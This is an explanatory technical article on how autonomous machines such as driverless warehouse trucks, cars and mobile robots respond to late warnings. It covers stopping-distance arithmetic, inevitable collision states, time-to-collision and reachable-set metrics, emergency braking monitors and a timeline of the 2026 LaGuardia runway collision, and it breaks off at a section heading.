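# How autonomous systems should respond to warnings when a failure is already under way

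## What counts as a warning and how a failure unfolds

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars and trucks, aircraft on autopilot, the automatic controls of a chemical plant, and software agents that operate a computer for someone. Much of safety engineering tries to prevent such systems from failing. A different problem arises once a failure is under way, meaning that a chain of events will end in harm unless someone or something interrupts it. A warning often arrives at that point, when the system has a few seconds, sometimes less than one, to respond in a way that still makes a difference.

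Aviation, road transport, shipping and heavy industry have each developed their own solutions to this problem and their own terms for them. An airliner's collision avoidance system issues resolution advisories, which are orders to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. A refinery has trips, which shut equipment down automatically. Factory robots make protective stops. The underlying events are similar enough that one small invented example can introduce the basic terms.

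### Four seconds in a warehouse

A driverless truck is moving a pallet along a warehouse aisle at 2 metres per second. Eight metres ahead, a worker steps out from between two racks with her back to the truck. The truck's scanner does not detect her. A colleague further along the aisle sees both of them and shouts "stop". The truck has a microphone and speech recognition, and its brakes can stop it from full speed in one second, over one metre.

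The 2020 edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for driverless industrial trucks required them to stop before their rigid parts touch a stationary person. But TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, lists people who step sideways into a truck's path among the situations outside the standard's scope, so a truck can meet the standard and still hit someone.

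| Event | Seconds after the hazard arises | Distance to the worker if the truck has not braked |
|---|---|---|
| The worker steps into the path | 0.0 | 8.0 m |
| The colleague notices | 1.2 | 5.6 m |
| The colleague shouts | 1.9 | 4.2 m |
| The speech software recognises the word | 2.5 | 3.0 m |
| The brakes engage | 2.8 | 2.4 m |
| Last moment to avoid | 3.5 | 1.0 m |
| Impact | 4.0 | 0 m |

The time to collision, which is the time until impact if the truck and the worker keep their speed and course, starts at 4 seconds. The last moment to avoid the collision is half a second before impact, because the truck needs the final metre to brake. The brakes must therefore engage within 3.5 seconds. The colleague takes 1.2 seconds to notice the danger and 0.7 to decide to shout and do so, the speech software takes 0.6, and the signal takes 0.3 to get from the software to the brakes. That leaves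 0.7 seconds to spare, and the truck stops 1.4 metres short of the worker. Had the colleague noticed 0.8 seconds later, the brakes would have engaged a tenth of a second too late and the truck would have hit the worker. In that case, making either the software or the colleague's shout 0.2 seconds faster would have saved her.

Safety engineers have long done this sum for factory machines. A light curtain is a screen of beams in front of, say, a metal press, and the press stops when a hand breaks a beam. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, gives a formula for the minimum distance D between the curtain and the danger point:

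D = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

K is an assumed hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. Ts is the time the press takes to stop, Tc the response time of the control system, and Tr that of the sensing device and its interface. Tbm allows for variation in the stopping time, and Dpf adds the distance a hand can travel past the beams before they react. The formula multiplies the sum of the four times by K, so an extra tenth of a second in any of them adds 16 centimetres to the safety distance.

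ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) combines the delays into an overall system response time, which runs from when the sensor trips until the machine has reached the intended reduction in risk. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the speeds used with it, which are 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. The ISO standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall. An engineer installing a press can allow for a longer response time by placing the light curtain further back. In a warehouse aisle, the distance is set by where the worker steps out, and the machine has to respond within the time that distance allows.

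Alarms can come only slightly too late to be useful. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, simulated a model-scale car in crossing traffic and counted an alarm as usable only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before braking could no longer prevent a crash. In 2,000 runs there were 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. In 78 of these, detectors raised alarms but none was usable, and the best one typically came 0.05 seconds after the deadline. When the team delayed all sensor readings by 0.1 seconds, the number of preventable collisions rose from 309 to 969.

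The same arithmetic applies when a person has to avoid the collision. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a street-corner installation that alerts pedestrians to approaching cyclists with a light and a bell. It measures the "estimated warning budget", the time from the first alert to the cyclist's closest approach. The mean over 19 scripted scenarios was 3.3 seconds, and an attentive pedestrian needs 0.84 seconds to perceive and react. When a cyclist swerved late, the budget was zero. These figures come from geometry alone, and nobody has yet tested whether real pedestrians would understand the bell in time.

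### The basic terms

A warning is a message or signal, such as "Behind you!", that harm is likely unless something changes. A command tells the receiver which action to take. The colleague's "stop" is a command, though anyone who hears it will also infer that there is danger. The worker may hear it too and stand still in the truck's path.

Single words can easily blur this difference. In the driving study *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right" to the driver of a partly automated car. In some drives the word gave the direction of the free lane, and in others the side the hazard was on, so "left" could mean either "go left" or "danger on the left".

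If the worker was never going to enter the truck's path, the shout is a false alarm. If she is in the path and neither a person nor a sensor raises the alarm, that is a missed alarm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* makes the same distinction in its driving experiments. An alarm can also be correct but useless, as when a truck beeps at every shelf it passes at a safe distance. Engineers call these nuisance alarms, and *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* attributes them to tightly coupled equipment, small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety.

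Earlier warnings are more often false. If a colleague shouts as soon as the worker turns towards the aisle, the warning comes a second sooner, but the worker may turn back. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes this risk for drivers, who may be alerted to a threat that then disappears. Designers mostly accept the false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and people who get many false alarms may come to respond slowly or not at all.

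Suppose the colleague, who is closer, hits the truck's emergency stop button instead of shouting. This is an override, an action by which a person or system cancels or replaces what another is doing. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the emergency stop takes priority over every operating mode, and releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

A handover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person, or back. The truck would make a handover if it passed the steering to an operator after meeting an obstacle it could not classify. For this kind of situation, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) defines a manual mode in which the operator controls everything the truck does. The EU's Machinery Regulation gives a remote supervisor much less freedom, allowing them only to stop or start an autonomous mobile machine or to move it to "a safe position and a safe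 state".

A safe state is a condition in which the machine should cause no further harm. For the truck, it is standing still with the brakes on until someone has checked the aisle. Cutting the power does not always put a machine in a safe state. In the design study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the safe state of a two-legged robot is standing balanced, since it would collapse without power. The robot remains in that state until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop by hand.

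### Where warnings come from

The truck's own sensors are the quickest source of warnings because a detection can go straight to the brakes. But they cover only what lies in their line of sight. When a sensor itself fails, the truck has no sign of it, because a scanner that misses the worker gives the control software the same reading as an empty aisle.

Another machine, such as a camera at the end of the aisle, may have the view that the truck lacks. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, calculated how much such a view helps on a motorway at 130 kilometres per hour when a car suddenly brakes hard. On-board sensors detect only the car directly in front, so a driver two cars back reacts only after the driver in between has reacted, and the delays add up. The model assumes that a driver without any aid takes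 2.5 seconds to react, so the second follower brakes 5 seconds after the first car.

A radio message from the braking car can reach the second follower without waiting for the driver in between to react. The message takes a hundredth of a second to generate and at most about a tenth to arrive. If an alerted driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, as assumed in the model, the second follower could start braking in under 0.9 seconds. Both cars need a radio, so the chance of a useful message grows roughly with the square of the share of equipped cars. In the simulation, radio did better than sensors only once more than 20% of cars had it.

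People are usually the slowest source of warnings, but the only one that can notice a danger no designer thought of. Most of their warnings are spoken, and the machine has to turn the speech into a signal. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis for a robot that assists at breast screening, lists reasons a spoken stop might take effect too late: slow speech processing, a stalled user interface, delay in reaching the motion controller, and system overload. It proposes a separate high-priority channel with a guaranteed maximum response time.

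A radio stop button bypasses the speech software but still has some delay. *Athena* (2026) tested one on a tracked rescue robot, triggering it a thousand times in each of five settings. It worked reliably, but in the worst setting the delay was long enough to double a human reaction time. The robot also loses power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds, so a lost connection stops it.

### Layers of protection

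Designers arrange protection in layers to give themselves more than one chance to interrupt a failure. Normal control keeps the machine within its intended limits. If that fails, an alert prompts a person to step in. The next layer intervenes automatically, without waiting for a person to respond. Any layers after that can only reduce the harm. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists similar functions for industrial plants, which normally divide them among process control, alarm and protection systems.

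In the warehouse, normal control can act long before an emergency, by sending the truck through an empty aisle or slowing it down near blind corners. For example, under a rule that TÜV Rheinland reproduces from the ISO standard, a truck whose person detection is muted in a hazard zone may go no faster than 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, the truck would take 27 seconds to travel the 8 metres to the worker.

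The EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to alert their supervisor to dangerous situations "present or impending". Responding to an alert would take much of the 3.5 seconds available, because a supervisor at a desk would have to read it, find the right camera picture, decide and press a button. Automatic intervention is faster but has fewer options. ISO defines a virtual bumper as a contactless sensor whose signal can make the truck stop, slow down or change its path. An ordinary bumper works by touch, and its signal can only stop the truck.

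Each layer also starts from the speed and distance that the earlier ones left. If the truck brakes at 3.6 seconds, a tenth of a second too late, it hits the worker at 0.9 metres per second with about a fifth of its original energy. Braking then still makes the collision less severe but can no longer prevent it. The EU's Machinery Regulation is consistent with this reasoning. It requires an emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them, and exempts machines where the device would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

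### Why a warning in mid-failure is different

Most alerts can wait. If the truck reports a low battery, the supervisor can look at the gauge, ask a technician or leave it until lunch.

The truck had to act on the shout without confirming it first, because confirming it would have taken time away from acting. It had 0.7 seconds to spare. If its software had waited one more second for a second shout, the truck would have hit the worker at about 1.5 metres per second. The voice-controlled robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) carries out an ordinary instruction only when the speaker ends it with "execute", but "STOP" halts the arm without confirmation and holds it until someone says "OKAY". The stop word worked in every trial, though with only three speakers.

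The truck is also moving, with a pallet that hard braking may throw off, and the worker is moving too. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and with a badly stacked pallet those two requirements conflict.

Doing nothing in response to a warning is also a choice. An unanswered battery alert leaves things more or less as they were, but a truck that does not respond to the shout keeps moving towards the worker at 2 metres per second. The right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A needless stop delays the warehouse by perhaps a minute. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* rates an unintended stop as a low hazard and a late one as a high hazard. That ranking holds only where stopping is safe. A car that halts in the fast lane endangers the people behind it, and an aircraft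 in flight cannot stop at all.

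## The last moment at which harm can still be avoided

The warehouse truck had to start braking half a second before impact, a figure that depended only on its speed and brakes. The calculation is harder for a car that can also steer, and harder still for any machine with people moving around it. Roboticists instead ask when a machine has no way left to avoid a collision.

### Inevitable collision states

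Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave that name to states from which every possible future movement of the machine ends in a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and heading for it at 100 kilometres per hour, too late for braking or turning to help. A car parked on the same spot is safe, because a state includes speed and direction as well as position.

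Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, writes the definition in symbols:

s is an inevitable collision state ⇔ ∀φ ∈ Φ, ∃t : φ(s, t) is a collision state

A collision is inevitable when every control sequence the machine could carry out from its present state leads to a collision at some point. One such sequence might be "brake hard for two seconds, then stay put". Finding one collision-free sequence is enough to show that the state is still safe, but showing that a collision is inevitable means ruling out all of them.

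The last moment to avoid a collision is just before the machine enters a state from which collision is inevitable. LaValle shows how this moment depends on speed, using the example of a point of mass 1 that moves along a line and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 unit. At speed v the point needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop, so every position closer than that to an obstacle ahead is in the region of inevitable collision. When the point is at rest, this region is no larger than the obstacle itself, but it starts half a unit before the obstacle at speed 1, two units before it at speed 2, and eight units before it at speed 4.

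In two or three dimensions a machine can swerve around small obstacles, and the region of inevitable collision has a more complicated shape. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with no way out. The region includes the whole cave and every state outside the cave from which the pilot can no longer avoid flying in. The last moment to avoid a crash can therefore come long before the plane is near a wall.

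### Braking and steering

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and can brake with a constant deceleration a. It stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers

d = v²/(2a)

and the driver has to start braking at least that far from the obstacle.

To steer around the obstacle, the car must move sideways by some distance w. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y it moves ½a_y·t² in t seconds, and setting this equal to w gives

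t = √(2w/a_y)

This formula does not include speed, so a faster car needs the same time to move over, though it travels farther in that time.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 6 m/s². To avoid an obstacle ahead, it must either stop or move 2 metres sideways. Stopping takes 400/16 = 25 metres. Moving sideways takes √(4/6) = 0.82 seconds, in which the car covers about 16 metres. Between 25 and 16 metres from the obstacle, for a little over four tenths of a second, the car can still swerve but can no longer stop in time.

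Below about 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour), the order reverses, and the car can still avoid a collision by braking after it is too late to swerve. At 10 metres per second, it needs 6.3 metres to stop and 8.2 to swerve. The steering figure is also optimistic, since it holds only if the car reaches its full sideways acceleration at once, the next lane is empty and there is room to straighten up afterwards.

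If the car brakes half a second late, it has only 15 metres left and hits at √(v² − 2a × 15) = √160, or about 12.6 metres per second. By then it is also too late to swerve. Even a tenth of a second's delay means an impact at 5.7 metres per second, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking and another 25 metres before stopping, so the warning has to come at least 55 metres from the obstacle. An automatic brake with a delay of 0.3 seconds needs the warning at 31 metres. If both get the warning at 40 metres, the automatic brake stops the car with 9 metres to spare, and the driver hits the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) assumes an average reaction time of 2.5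 seconds, which moves the driver's warning point to 75 metres. The section on handovers covers drivers who have to take over from an automated system.

A machine needs more distance when an obstacle is moving towards it. Fraichard shows that if the obstacle approaches at speed v_b and never stops, the machine needs (v + v_b)²/(2a), because it has to brake and then back away at the obstacle's speed. The warehouse truck needs 1 metre to avoid a stationary worker. If she walks backwards towards it at 1.5 metres per second, it needs 3.1 metres and must be able to reverse.

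### Time to collision, time to brake and time to react

Engineers usually express these limits as times, which are a type of criticality metric. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. Time to brake is how long the car can continue before it has to brake at full force, and time to steer is the equivalent for a swerve. *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, by Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, defines time to react as the longest time the car can stay on its present course and still be able to avoid a collision. If braking and steering are the only options, time to react is the larger of time to brake and time to steer.

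For the car in the example, with a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds:

| Distance | Time to collision | Time to brake | Time to steer | What can still prevent the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.0 s | 1.75 s | 2.18 s | A warned driver can stop |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | 1.68 s | A warned driver can swerve but not stop |
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 0.75 s | 1.18 s | An automatic system can stop or swerve |
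| 20 m | 1.0 s | passed | 0.18 s | Only a swerve within 0.18 s |
| 15 m | 0.75 s | passed | passed | Nothing |

Time to collision falls steadily from row to row and doesn't show when the options run out, so a fixed threshold on it will be wrong at most speeds. The emergency brake in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) subtracts one second from the time to collision. It brakes if the result is under 2.5 seconds and the obstacle is between 3 and 25 metres away. At 5 metres per second, the car would brake 17.5 metres from an obstacle, though it needs less than 2 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, it would brake at 25 metres, which on the figures above leaves no room for delays in the brakes.

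The constant-speed assumption can also hide a danger altogether. If one car follows another 15 metres behind, both at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is infinite because the gap never closes. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 seconds later, they collide two seconds after the front car started braking, at a relative speed of 12 metres per second.

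Time to collision can also fail to show danger at junctions. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, explain that if a program treats vehicles as points, it predicts a collision only when both would be at exactly the same place and time. Points on crossing paths almost never meet, so the time to collision is infinite in many dangerous scenes. Giving the vehicles their real size helps, as does calculating several possible paths for each, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise against relying on this metric alone at urban intersections.

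Time to collision does worst with pedestrians, who can stop or turn at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares several metrics on simulated accidents. Time to collision identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though 99% of those it marked were critical. Another metric, time to accident, identified 97%, but only 9% of those it marked were critical. The team's own metric, which uses a zone covering everywhere a pedestrian could walk in the next few seconds, identified 45% and was right 96% of the time. Some of its advantage probably comes from the test, since the team also used zones of possible movement to decide which pedestrians counted as critical.

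### Reachable sets

A constant-speed forecast follows a single future, whereas a reachable set contains every state a vehicle could get into within the limits of its engine, brakes and tyres. Söntges and colleagues use reachable sets to work out when a car loses its last escape. Their program calculates every state the car could reach from its present one in the next tenth of a second, with an acceleration of up to 10 m/s² along each axis. It deletes the states in which the car would collide with a place where another vehicle might be, then repeats the step from those that remain. If no states are left before the end of a three-second horizon, the car has no escape. The program repeats this calculation for a car that stays on its course for slightly more or less time, until it finds the earliest point on that course from which the set becomes empty.

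Calculating the exact set would take too long, so the program uses one that is slightly too large. If even the oversized set is empty, there is certainly no escape. The result is an upper limit on the time to react, and Söntges and colleagues checked it by searching for the latest manoeuvre that still worked. The true last moment lies between the limit and the start of that manoeuvre. For a car at 20 metres per second with a stationary obstacle in its lane, the limit was 0.79 seconds and the latest manoeuvre they found started at 0.72. At an intersection the figures were 1.1 and 1.0 seconds, and at a T-junction 0.5 and 0.3. Each set took less than a tenth of a second to compute, though predicting the movements of other vehicles added about 0.03 seconds per vehicle.

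Most planning programs try out a limited number of manoeuvres, so they can miss an escape that exists. For this reason, Söntges and Althoff, in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, consider such planners unsuitable for showing that a crash is unavoidable. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) turned to reachable sets for the same reason in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*. The calculation can also run backwards from the collision. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) gives a method for enclosing all the states from which a system cannot avoid entering a given region.

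Which limit to use depends on the system's purpose. A system that is supposed to prevent the crash has to act by the last escape it has found, 0.72 seconds in the example. A system that only softens unavoidable crashes can wait until 0.79 seconds. Söntges and colleagues want such systems to wait until no escape exists, so that the driver keeps control for as long as possible. But the car at 20 metres per second could avoid the crash by braking at 25 metres. If the automatic brake waits until swerving has become impossible too, at 16 metres, and the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at almost 12 metres per second.

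Learning the boundary from examples takes less computation than calculating it. For *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), four drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres, about a third of which ended in a collision. A program learned from these to estimate, for any state of the car, whether a collision could still be avoided. The estimate is quick to obtain but, unlike a calculated limit, comes with no guarantee.

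Reachable sets can also cover what other road users might do, but they are then often too cautious. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) compares them with constant-speed time to collision on recorded drives. In one case, the time to collision was between 3 and 7 seconds, while the reachable sets overlapped after 2.7 seconds. For 19 seconds, however, the detection software had reported a vehicle that did not exist, so the earlier alarm would have been false. In another case, both cars had stopped, yet the reachable sets still gave a collision in one to two seconds. The team had already limited the assumed accelerations to those of normal driving. Had it assumed the vehicles' full capabilities, nearly every object would have counted as a risk.

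### People who cannot be predicted

Fraichard described the extreme form of this problem in a later article in *ERCIM News*. The further ahead a robot looks, the larger the area each person could have reached, until every position might be occupied and no safe path is left. A robot that obeyed the strict rule in a busy pedestrian zone would stand still most of the time.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, replace the yes-or-no answer to whether a collision is inevitable with a probability. Their program predicts where each person is likely to be and calculates the chance that the robot gets through each time step without a collision. It multiplies these chances to get the chance of avoiding a collision throughout a braking manoeuvre, then compares a range of manoeuvres and picks the best. If three manoeuvres have an 80, 90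 and 97% chance of avoiding a collision, the probability of collision for the present state is 3%. In an inevitable collision state, that probability is 100%.

The method also allows for people stepping out of the way, with a setting for how hard they try. This lowers the estimated risk, so the robot can keep moving in places where the strict rule would stop it. But at each step the program counts only the person most likely to be hit, so the estimate is a lower bound, and the real risk in a dense crowd could be well above it.

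Some robots may have avoided collisions only because people stepped aside. In 2007 Fraichard examined robots in everyday use, including museum guides, an automated wheelchair and container carriers in the port of Rotterdam, against three safety criteria. A safe machine has to consider its own braking and steering limits, consider the future movements of everything around it, and look ahead without a fixed time limit. None of the robots met all three. The museum guides, for example, treated moving visitors as stationary. Yet the robots that worked in crowds had done so for a long time without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that the visitors had done all the avoiding, in which case the same robots might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people.

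*Motion Safety with People* argues that no robot moving among people can be guaranteed never to collide with them. Existing proofs of safety need assumptions that seldom hold. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, mention two such assumptions, that the robot's top speed is some multiple of everyone else's and that moving objects always appear far enough away. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports safety without a time limit in two special cases but not in general.

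Designers can then either reduce the risk as far as possible, with no guarantee, or guarantee something weaker. Fraichard prefers the second: "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." The weaker guarantee, called passive motion safety, is that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. The warehouse truck needs 3.1 metres to avoid the worker who walks backwards into its path. To be at rest when she reaches it, it needs only 2.5 metres: 1 metre to brake and 1.5 metres for the distance she covers in the second it takes to stop.

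Bouraine and colleagues prove that a robot can guarantee it will have stopped before any collision, without knowing what anyone around it will do, as long as there is an upper limit on how fast they move. Their program accepts a movement only if the robot could still brake to a stop afterwards without hitting anything. The robot begins at rest, which satisfies the condition, and at every later step it can fall back on the braking manoeuvre approved the step before, so it always has at least one acceptable option. If everyone in the area followed the same rule, there would be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one party to be moving. The guarantee is much less useful where stopping is dangerous, as in the fast lane, or impossible, as in flight.

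### Emergency braking monitors

Automatic brakes face the same trade-off as warnings, because acting earlier means more false alarms. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) describes a system for cars that exchange their positions by radio, which brakes gently at first and then at full force. Gentle braking starts when the predicted distance to the crash is no longer than the stopping distance and the time to collision is below a limit such as 2 seconds. The time limit is meant to reduce needless braking. At high speed, gentle braking would have to start sooner than the limit allows to prevent the crash by itself, and the designers accept that it won't. The partial brake in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) also waits until the time to brake has fallen to zero.

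At that point there is no room for any delay. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add the delay to the formula. Their monitor is a separate computer with its own laser scanner, and it can stop the car if the main driving software misses something. It watches a corridor of length

s = v·τ + v²/(2a) + buffer

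where τ is the delay between the command and the brakes. At 30 kilometres per hour with braking at 7.5 m/s², the middle term is 4.6 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would add another 1.7. The monitor waits for two or three consecutive scans before it brakes, so that one bad reading does not stop the car. At ten scans per second that costs up to 0.2 seconds more, which has to come out of the margin.

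The shape of the corridor mattered as much as its length. In simulated drives at up to 30 kilometres per hour, Pan and colleagues put a post at the outer edge of the car's path, on straight roads and on bends. They compared their corridor, which covered everything the car's body would sweep through, with two simpler ones. With a parallelogram in front of the car, the monitor detected the post in every run, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of them. On tight bends the post entered the parallelogram only when it was already within braking distance. With a strip that followed the path of the rear corners, the monitor missed the post altogether in 58% of runs. With their own corridor, there were no collisions. A detection rate alone therefore does not show whether a monitor detects obstacles early enough to avoid them.

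Chahine and colleagues looked for a better signal of how little room is left. Many automated vehicles steer by solving an optimisation problem several times a second, with safety distances as constraints. The solution includes a number for each constraint that measures how much effort it takes to respect it. Chahine and colleagues call the sum of these numbers "dual stress". It rises when escape becomes difficult, and can differ greatly between two situations in which the obstacle is equally close. At the same false alarm rate, dual stress gave a usable warning in 69% of the collisions that braking could have prevented, compared with 47% for a set of 15 detectors based on distance and time to collision.

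In 85 collisions, only dual stress raised an alarm in time. When the team re-ran these with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82. They did not test braking at other moments, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the alarm's timing. The conventional detectors were better at giving warnings more than half a second ahead of the deadline.

An automated vehicle can fail to brake while it still has time to stop. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a group of tests in which an automated vehicle had to respond to another vehicle crossing its path. In every run without a collision, it braked after 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. In six runs it crashed without braking, although the deceleration it needed was within its limits. Those runs began with a time to collision of 1.14 to 1.25 seconds, but in others that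 began at 1.21 to 1.28 seconds it braked and avoided the crash. The point after which the vehicle failed to avoid a crash varied between runs, and it came before the point at which braking could no longer have prevented one.

### Keeping count of the time left

As the table above shows, the right response to the same warning, "obstacle ahead", depends on the distance left. At 60 metres the car can pass the warning on to the driver. At 40 metres only an automatic response can prevent the collision, and at 15 metres the car can only make the impact less severe, which the section on road vehicles covers. Because the choice between these responses depends on the time left to react, a machine should calculate that time continuously, before any warning arrives.

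The time left to avoid harm also determines how long the machine can spend checking a warning. With an obstacle at 40 metres and a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, the car has 0.45 seconds to decide. If it can also swerve, and its steering has the same delay, it has 0.88 seconds. In industrial plants, engineers use a similar limit, the process safety time, to set how long an alarm response can take.

Many warnings concern something the machine has not detected, like the worker in the warehouse. Because its own sensors give it no obstacle to measure from, its time to react appears unlimited. It can still keep its stopping distance and a list of free escape routes up to date in case an obstacle appears. Pan and colleagues' corridor does part of this, since its length depends on the car's speed and brakes, not on whether anything is in it. When a warning includes a position, the machine only has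 to compare that position with the stopping distance and routes it has already worked out.

The machine has to update its stored values as conditions change. If a wet road halves the available braking from 8 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres. When Chahine and colleagues reduced the tyre grip in their simulation by a quarter, the number of collisions that timely braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 402. Speed is the one factor the machine can change itself. Slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 25 metres to 14 and leaves more time to act on the next warning.

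## Understanding a warning and deciding whether to believe it

Knowing how many seconds are left is of little use if the warning is unclear or its receiver cannot tell whether it is true. On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The collision killed both pilots and seriously injured six other people. Red lights had shone at the crossing for half a minute, and the air traffic controller had twice ordered the truck to stop. A person was driving the truck, but an automated truck in its place would have had to interpret the same lights and radio calls.

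### Half a minute at LaGuardia

Seven emergency vehicles had to cross runway 4 to reach an aircraft that had declared an emergency near one of the terminals. One of the two controllers in the tower was coordinating the emergency, so the other was instructing aircraft and vehicles on two radio frequencies. A vehicle with the call sign Truck 7 asked for permission to cross, but another transmission drowned out the call. After a second attempt, its crew left the request to the fire truck, Truck 1, which moved to the front of the queue.

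The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating. The times below come from its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

| Time | Seconds to impact | Event | Aircraft to crossing | Truck 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red lights come on at the crossing | 2,200 m | Stationary, 140 m from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | Controller clears the trucks to cross | 1,340 m | Not yet moving |
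| 23:37:07 | 17 | Truck 1 confirms and moves off | 1,130 m | Starting |
| 23:37:12 | 12 | Controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then orders a stop | 780 m | About 120 m from the runway, speeding up |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | Main wheels touch down | 440 m | Crosses the holding line at 39 km/h |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | Controller orders a stop again, aircraft starts braking | | Just over 30 m from the runway at 47 km/h |
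| 23:37:21 | 3 | Red lights go out | | Almost at the runway |
| 23:37:22 | 2 | Nose wheel touches down | 120 m | Enters the runway at 48 km/h |
| 23:37:24 | 0 | Collision, aircraft at 167 km/h | 0 m | Turning left |

Press accounts differ by some seconds. CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* reports that the controller cleared the trucks at 23:36:55, nine seconds earlier than the NTSB's time. The entry for 23:37:12 covers two transmissions, a taxi instruction and then the order to stop. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported from an NTSB briefing that the order came nine seconds before the end of the cockpit recording, which would put it at about 23:37:15.

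The truck's turret operator recalled hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency without knowing whom it was for. Then he heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", realised that the order was for his crew, and noticed that they had entered the runway. His memory is the main evidence that the earlier order named nobody, since the NTSB's timeline has the controller instructing Truck 1 both times. FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, quotes the safety consultant John Cox, who found the confusion understandable because the controller had just been directing an aircraft and did not begin the order with "Truck 1". The driver of Truck 7 also called "stop stop stop" over the radio after seeing the aircraft, but there is no recording of the fire crews' communications.

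The five seconds between the two orders probably decided the outcome. At about 23:37:15 the truck was about 95 metres from the runway and travelling at roughly 32 km/h, judging by its positions before and after. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to react and the truck could brake at 5 m/s², it would have stopped in about 21 metres. By 23:37:20 it needed 36 metres to stop and had just over 30. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions, but even with much worse ones the truck could have stopped in time at the earlier order.

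The red lights are an automatic system at 20 US airports. They come on at every equipped crossing when an aircraft approaches the runway, and go out at each crossing two or three seconds before the aircraft gets there, so their going out does not mean that the runway is clear. They worked this way here. They were red when the controller cleared the trucks, and they went out a second before Truck 1 entered the runway.

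The ground radar system that supplies data to the lights also alerts controllers to possible collisions, but it gave no alert. The lights need only the aircraft's position, while an alert needs reliable tracks of both the aircraft and the vehicle. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder to identify it to the radar. Because they stood close together, their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and the display showed only two targets. Truck 1 had a tablet that showed nearby aircraft and could alert the crew as they approached a runway, but it could not warn of a collision. According to CBS News, the Federal Aviation Administration had encouraged airports in May 2025 to use vehicle transponders, and the airport's operator is now fitting them at LaGuardia and two other airports.

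### What a usable warning contains

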